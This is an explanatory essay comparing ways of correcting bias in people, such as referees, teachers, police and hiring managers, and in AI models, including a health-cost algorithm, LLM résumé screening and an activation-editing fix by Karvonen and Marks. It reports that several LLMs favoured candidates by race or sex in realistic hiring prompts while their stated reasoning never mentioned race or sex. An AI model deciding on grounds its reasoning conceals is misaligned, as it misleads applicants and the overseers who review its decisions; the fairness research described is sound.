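The women's league, the WNBA, had its own referees, who would have heard the same news. *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (Colombe, Krumer and colleagues, 2025) found no racial bias in these referees' calls from 2004 to 2006. From 2007 to 2010, players received 0.26 fewer fouls per 40 minutes from crews of the other race than from crews of their own. By 2011–2014, this reverse bias had disappeared.

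The evidence is weaker than for the men's league. The estimate of 0.26 was statistically significant when human raters classified everyone's race from photographs. When an algorithm classified race instead, the estimate was 0.18 and could easily be due to chance.

If the effect is real, publicity may have pushed referees in one direction instead of making them more accurate. The NBA's bias may have ended up near zero because it was originally about the same size as that push. Colombe and colleagues recommend measuring the existing bias before trying to correct it.

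### Training against implicit bias

Few organisations can rely on a newspaper to expose their bias, so many use training to correct it. Much of this training is about implicit bias, meaning associations that influence people without deliberate thought. Psychologists usually measure these associations with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which times people as they sort words and names. People get a score indicating a negative stereotype of immigrants if they sort more slowly when immigrant names share a side of the screen with words like "smart" than with words like "lazy".

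Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Many procedures changed scores on implicit measures, but usually by less than 0.3 standard deviations, and behaviour changed less. Procedures that tried to directly weaken an association changed scores by 0.23 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.10. The changes in scores didn't account for the changes in behaviour, which undermines the idea that changing people's associations will change how they act. Forscher and colleagues warn that measurement problems could have hidden a connection.

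An effect of 0.10 standard deviations could still matter, since the average racial gap in the field experiment on 108 large firms was only about 0.05. But the confidence interval for the effect on behaviour runs from 0.01 to 0.20, and most of the studies tested brief procedures in a single session. Forscher said in the University of Arkansas' *Research Examines the Link Between Unconscious Bias and Behavior* that "barely any" had tried to measure changes over time.

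*Implicit Bias Training for Police* (Worden, Najdowski and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test on the job, covering 14,471 New York City police officers who were given a one-day course between May 2018 and April 2019. Groups of police commands took the course at different times, in random order, so those still waiting served as a comparison. The researchers checked whether training changed the share of stops, arrests, searches and other actions that involved Black or Hispanic people. None of the estimated effects was statistically significant.

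The officers did, however, become more aware of implicit bias and more willing to try to manage it, according to surveys reported by South Carolina Public Radio (2020). A department that judged the course by those surveys would have called it a success.

### Teachers who saw their own scores

People may respond better to evidence about themselves. In *Revealing Stereotypes*, Alesina, Carlana and colleagues gave the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to more than 1,300 teachers in northern Italy. Immigrant pupils there receive lower grades than native pupils with the same results on national tests. In about 100 schools, the researchers randomly chose whether teachers learned their IAT scores shortly before or shortly after giving end-of-semester grades. Teachers who learned their scores before grading gave immigrants higher grades relative to natives.

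This doesn't contradict the meta-analysis. The teachers' associations may have stayed the same while the teachers graded more deliberately.

In a second experiment, about 200 other teachers graded tests to which the researchers had randomly assigned native or immigrant names. All had read a general message about bias against immigrants, and half had also learned their own IAT score. On average, learning the score made no additional difference. But teachers with strong negative stereotypes reduced their grading gap only if they saw their score as well as the message. The effect came from those whose score surprised them, which suggests that some of the bias had persisted because the teachers didn't know about it.

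The correction wasn't well targeted. Alesina and colleagues note in an earlier version of the paper that revealing the scores may also change how unbiased teachers grade.

### A request just before shortlisting

Arslan, Chang and colleagues argue in *Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring* that much diversity training fails partly because people often take it long before they have a decision to make. They worked with a global engineering company that wanted to hire more women and people from abroad. Just before choosing whom to interview, some managers received a link to a seven-minute video in which two senior executives asked them to consider who was missing from their teams.

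The experiment covered 10,433 vacancies. Managers who were sent the video were 3.0 percentage points more likely to shortlist a woman than managers who were sent nothing, though the increase in hiring women could have been due to chance. They were also 2.1 points more likely to hire someone from abroad. A similar video about team effectiveness, which didn't mention diversity, had no clear effect.

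This is good evidence that a well-timed request can change hiring, but the study didn't measure whether the managers had been biased before. Arslan and colleagues acknowledge that managers may simply have done what a senior leader asked.

### Procedures that don't need self-knowledge

An organisation can also change its procedure so that a bias is less likely to affect the result. Markers of Italy's national tests, for example, grade answers without knowing whose they are. A recruiter who never sees a name can't respond to it, whether or not they know about their bias.

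Hiding names also prevents recruiters from making allowances for minority candidates. In a 2015 study of anonymous résumés in France, Luc Behaghel and colleagues found that firms using them became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. These firms had volunteered for the study, and they had treated minority candidates relatively well when they could see the names. *Designing more effective practices for reducing workplace inequality* (2020) recommends practices that take identity into account rather than formal evaluations that ignore it.

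A structured interview leaves the name visible but limits the interviewer's freedom. Every applicant gets the same questions, and the interviewer scores the answers on a scale fixed in advance, which makes it harder for the interviewer to decide afterwards that the preferred candidate's strengths matter most. In a 1998 meta-analysis, Allen Huffcutt and Philip Roth found smaller racial differences in scores when interviews were highly structured. The questions can still favour one group.

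*Disrupting the Effects of Implicit Bias* argues that police officers can hardly recognise their own implicit biases, so training is unlikely to work. It proposes reducing the use of discretion instead.

### Predicting illness instead of cost

Engineers can change a model's procedure too, starting with what it predicts. Hospitals in the United States used a commercial program to select patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs and treated the result as a measure of need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Mullainathan and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so predicted costs understated Black patients' need.

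The program didn't use race as an input, so the bias couldn't be corrected by removing it. The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. Under the original program, Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. The new version cut this excess by 84%.

This didn't require explaining any individual patient's score, but the researchers did need medical records that measured illness separately from spending, and a manufacturer willing to change the program. An employer who rents a language model doesn't have this option. The obvious alternative is to tell the model not to be biased.

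### Instructions that fail in realistic settings

Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four such instructions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of fair hiring principles. One explicitly ruled out discrimination in favour of disadvantaged groups as well as against them. The models decided whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in names and pronouns.

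The instructions seemed to work in simple tests, where the four downloadable models showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and the job's location. With details about Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any setting, averaged over the four instructions, was 12 points.

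Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The gaps are in the same direction as the slight tilt in audits from 2026, but they are much larger than in most of those audits.

Asking GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to reason before answering removed the racial gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no case in which a model gave race or sex as a reason in its reasoning. In a separate test of Claude 4 Sonnet, 63 résumés got a different decision when the name and pronouns changed, and the model's reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

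These results show that an employer can't rely on an instruction just because it worked in a simple test. Every prompt in the realistic tests contained an instruction, so the results don't show what effect the instructions had there. Without the instructions, the gaps might have been larger, or smaller if the instructions' mention of race made the models pay more attention to it.

### Editing the model's activations

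Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' internals. Their edit resembles the ablation an auditor can use to test whether a model relies on information about sex, but they kept it on for every decision. They carried out its four steps at each layer, once for race and once for sex.

1. Run the model on many short texts about people from two groups, such as Black and white applicants, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages *r*₁ and *r*₂.
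2. Find the direction that separates the groups. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual spread σ (plus a tiny constant ε to avoid dividing by zero), and scale the result to length 1:

   *d* = (*r*₁ − *r*₂) / (σ + ε), *u* = *d* / |*d*|

3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

   *b* = ½(*r*₁·*u* + *r*₂·*u*)

4. While the model processes an application, move each activation *v* to the midpoint:

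   *v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Suppose the averages for the two groups are 6 and 2 along the race direction, so the midpoint is 4. An activation at 5.5 moves down by 1.5 and one at 2.5 moves up by 1.5. Both end at 4, so later layers can't use that direction to tell the applications apart. Ordinary ablation would set both to 0, which is below both groups' averages. In the researchers' tests, this damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers.

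After the edit, the gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Karvonen and Marks found the directions using short invented scenarios, yet the edit worked on real résumés with realistic company details. The edit also reduced a gap that hiding names wouldn't have prevented, which arose when a résumé with no name mentioned a historically Black college, such as Howard, instead of a mostly white one, such as Georgetown.

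The table shows two possible costs. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before, realistic test | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

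The loss of general ability was small except in Gemma-3 12B, whose acceptance rate also rose by 13.5 points. Correcting bias can't fully explain this rise, although Karvonen and Marks say it is the main reason acceptance rates changed. If an edit brings two equally large groups to a rate between their original ones, the overall rate can change by at most half the gap, so even a gap of 12 points would allow a change of only 6. The edit apparently also made the model more lenient towards everyone.

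An employer that interviews a fixed number of people could adjust for greater leniency, but would also need to know whether the edited model still picks the best candidates, which the study didn't measure. The study also covered only two racial groups and two sexes, so the correction can't be assumed to reduce bias involving age or disability.

### People reviewing biased recommendations

Many employers rely on a human reviewer to catch a model's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Their experiment at the University of Washington tested whether human review removes racial bias.

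They recruited 575 people online, 528 of whom provided usable data, and showed them five résumés for each job. Two belonged to white men and two to Black, Asian or Hispanic men with similar qualifications, while the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to choose three. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two from one group and one from the other. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations so that they could control the bias. These are the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner:

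| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Estimated chance that a participant chose both white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without recommendations, participants showed no clear preference. When given biased recommendations, they matched a moderate bias almost exactly and reproduced most of a severe one, in either direction. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them.

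University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) takes the results under severe bias as a sign that awareness of a bias isn't enough to cancel it. Its evidence for this is thin. The paper describes asking participants about the quality and importance of the recommendations, but not asking whether they had noticed a racial pattern. Each person saw only one set of severely biased recommendations, and two recommended candidates of the same race could easily be a coincidence.

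Following the recommendations was also fairly sensible, because the four qualified candidates were about equally good and participants needed some way to choose. A reviewer might reject an obviously worse candidate even if the model recommended them. But a small bias mostly affects close decisions, and human review is least likely to correct it there.

People who took an implicit association test (IAT) before choosing candidates selected those who didn't fit racial stereotypes about 13% more often, though none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. A running count of how often the model recommends each group would probably help reviewers more, since the pattern is almost impossible to see in a single set of résumés.

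### How the corrections compare

Correcting a model can be much faster than correcting people. The New York police took about a year to put their officers through a one-day course, whereas an engineer can switch on an edit that applies to every application the model processes from then on, although a bad edit takes effect just as quickly. Only someone with access to the model's internals can make such edits, so an employer that rents GPT-4o has to rely on instructions, test them in its own setting and switch models if they fail.

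It is harder to say whether corrections last longer in people or in models. The NBA's referees showed no bias over four seasons, while the apparent overcorrection in the women's league faded in about the same time. An edit to a model lasts as long as the employer keeps that model. A replacement has different activations, so engineers have to find the directions again. Its bias may also be different, as it was between GPT-3.5-turbo and most later models.

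Correcting a bias can have side effects in both people and models, but the side effects of editing a model are easier to catch in advance. An engineer can run the edited model on thousands of old applications and discover that it has become too lenient before anyone uses it on new ones. Nobody could test how a newspaper story would affect referees before publishing it, and researchers documented the overcorrection in the women's league long after the games.

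Engineers have reduced biases in models they couldn't fully explain, so a model's opacity doesn't rule out correcting it. People have sometimes changed too, but in the clearest cases outsiders had measured something those people hadn't noticed.

People may still be better than models at using such a measurement. The Italian teachers with the strongest stereotypes ignored a general message about bias but responded to their own scores. Karvonen and Marks gave models only general messages. For a closer comparison, researchers could tell a model how far its past decisions had favoured one group, then test whether its later decisions close the gap, leave it unchanged or favour the other group.
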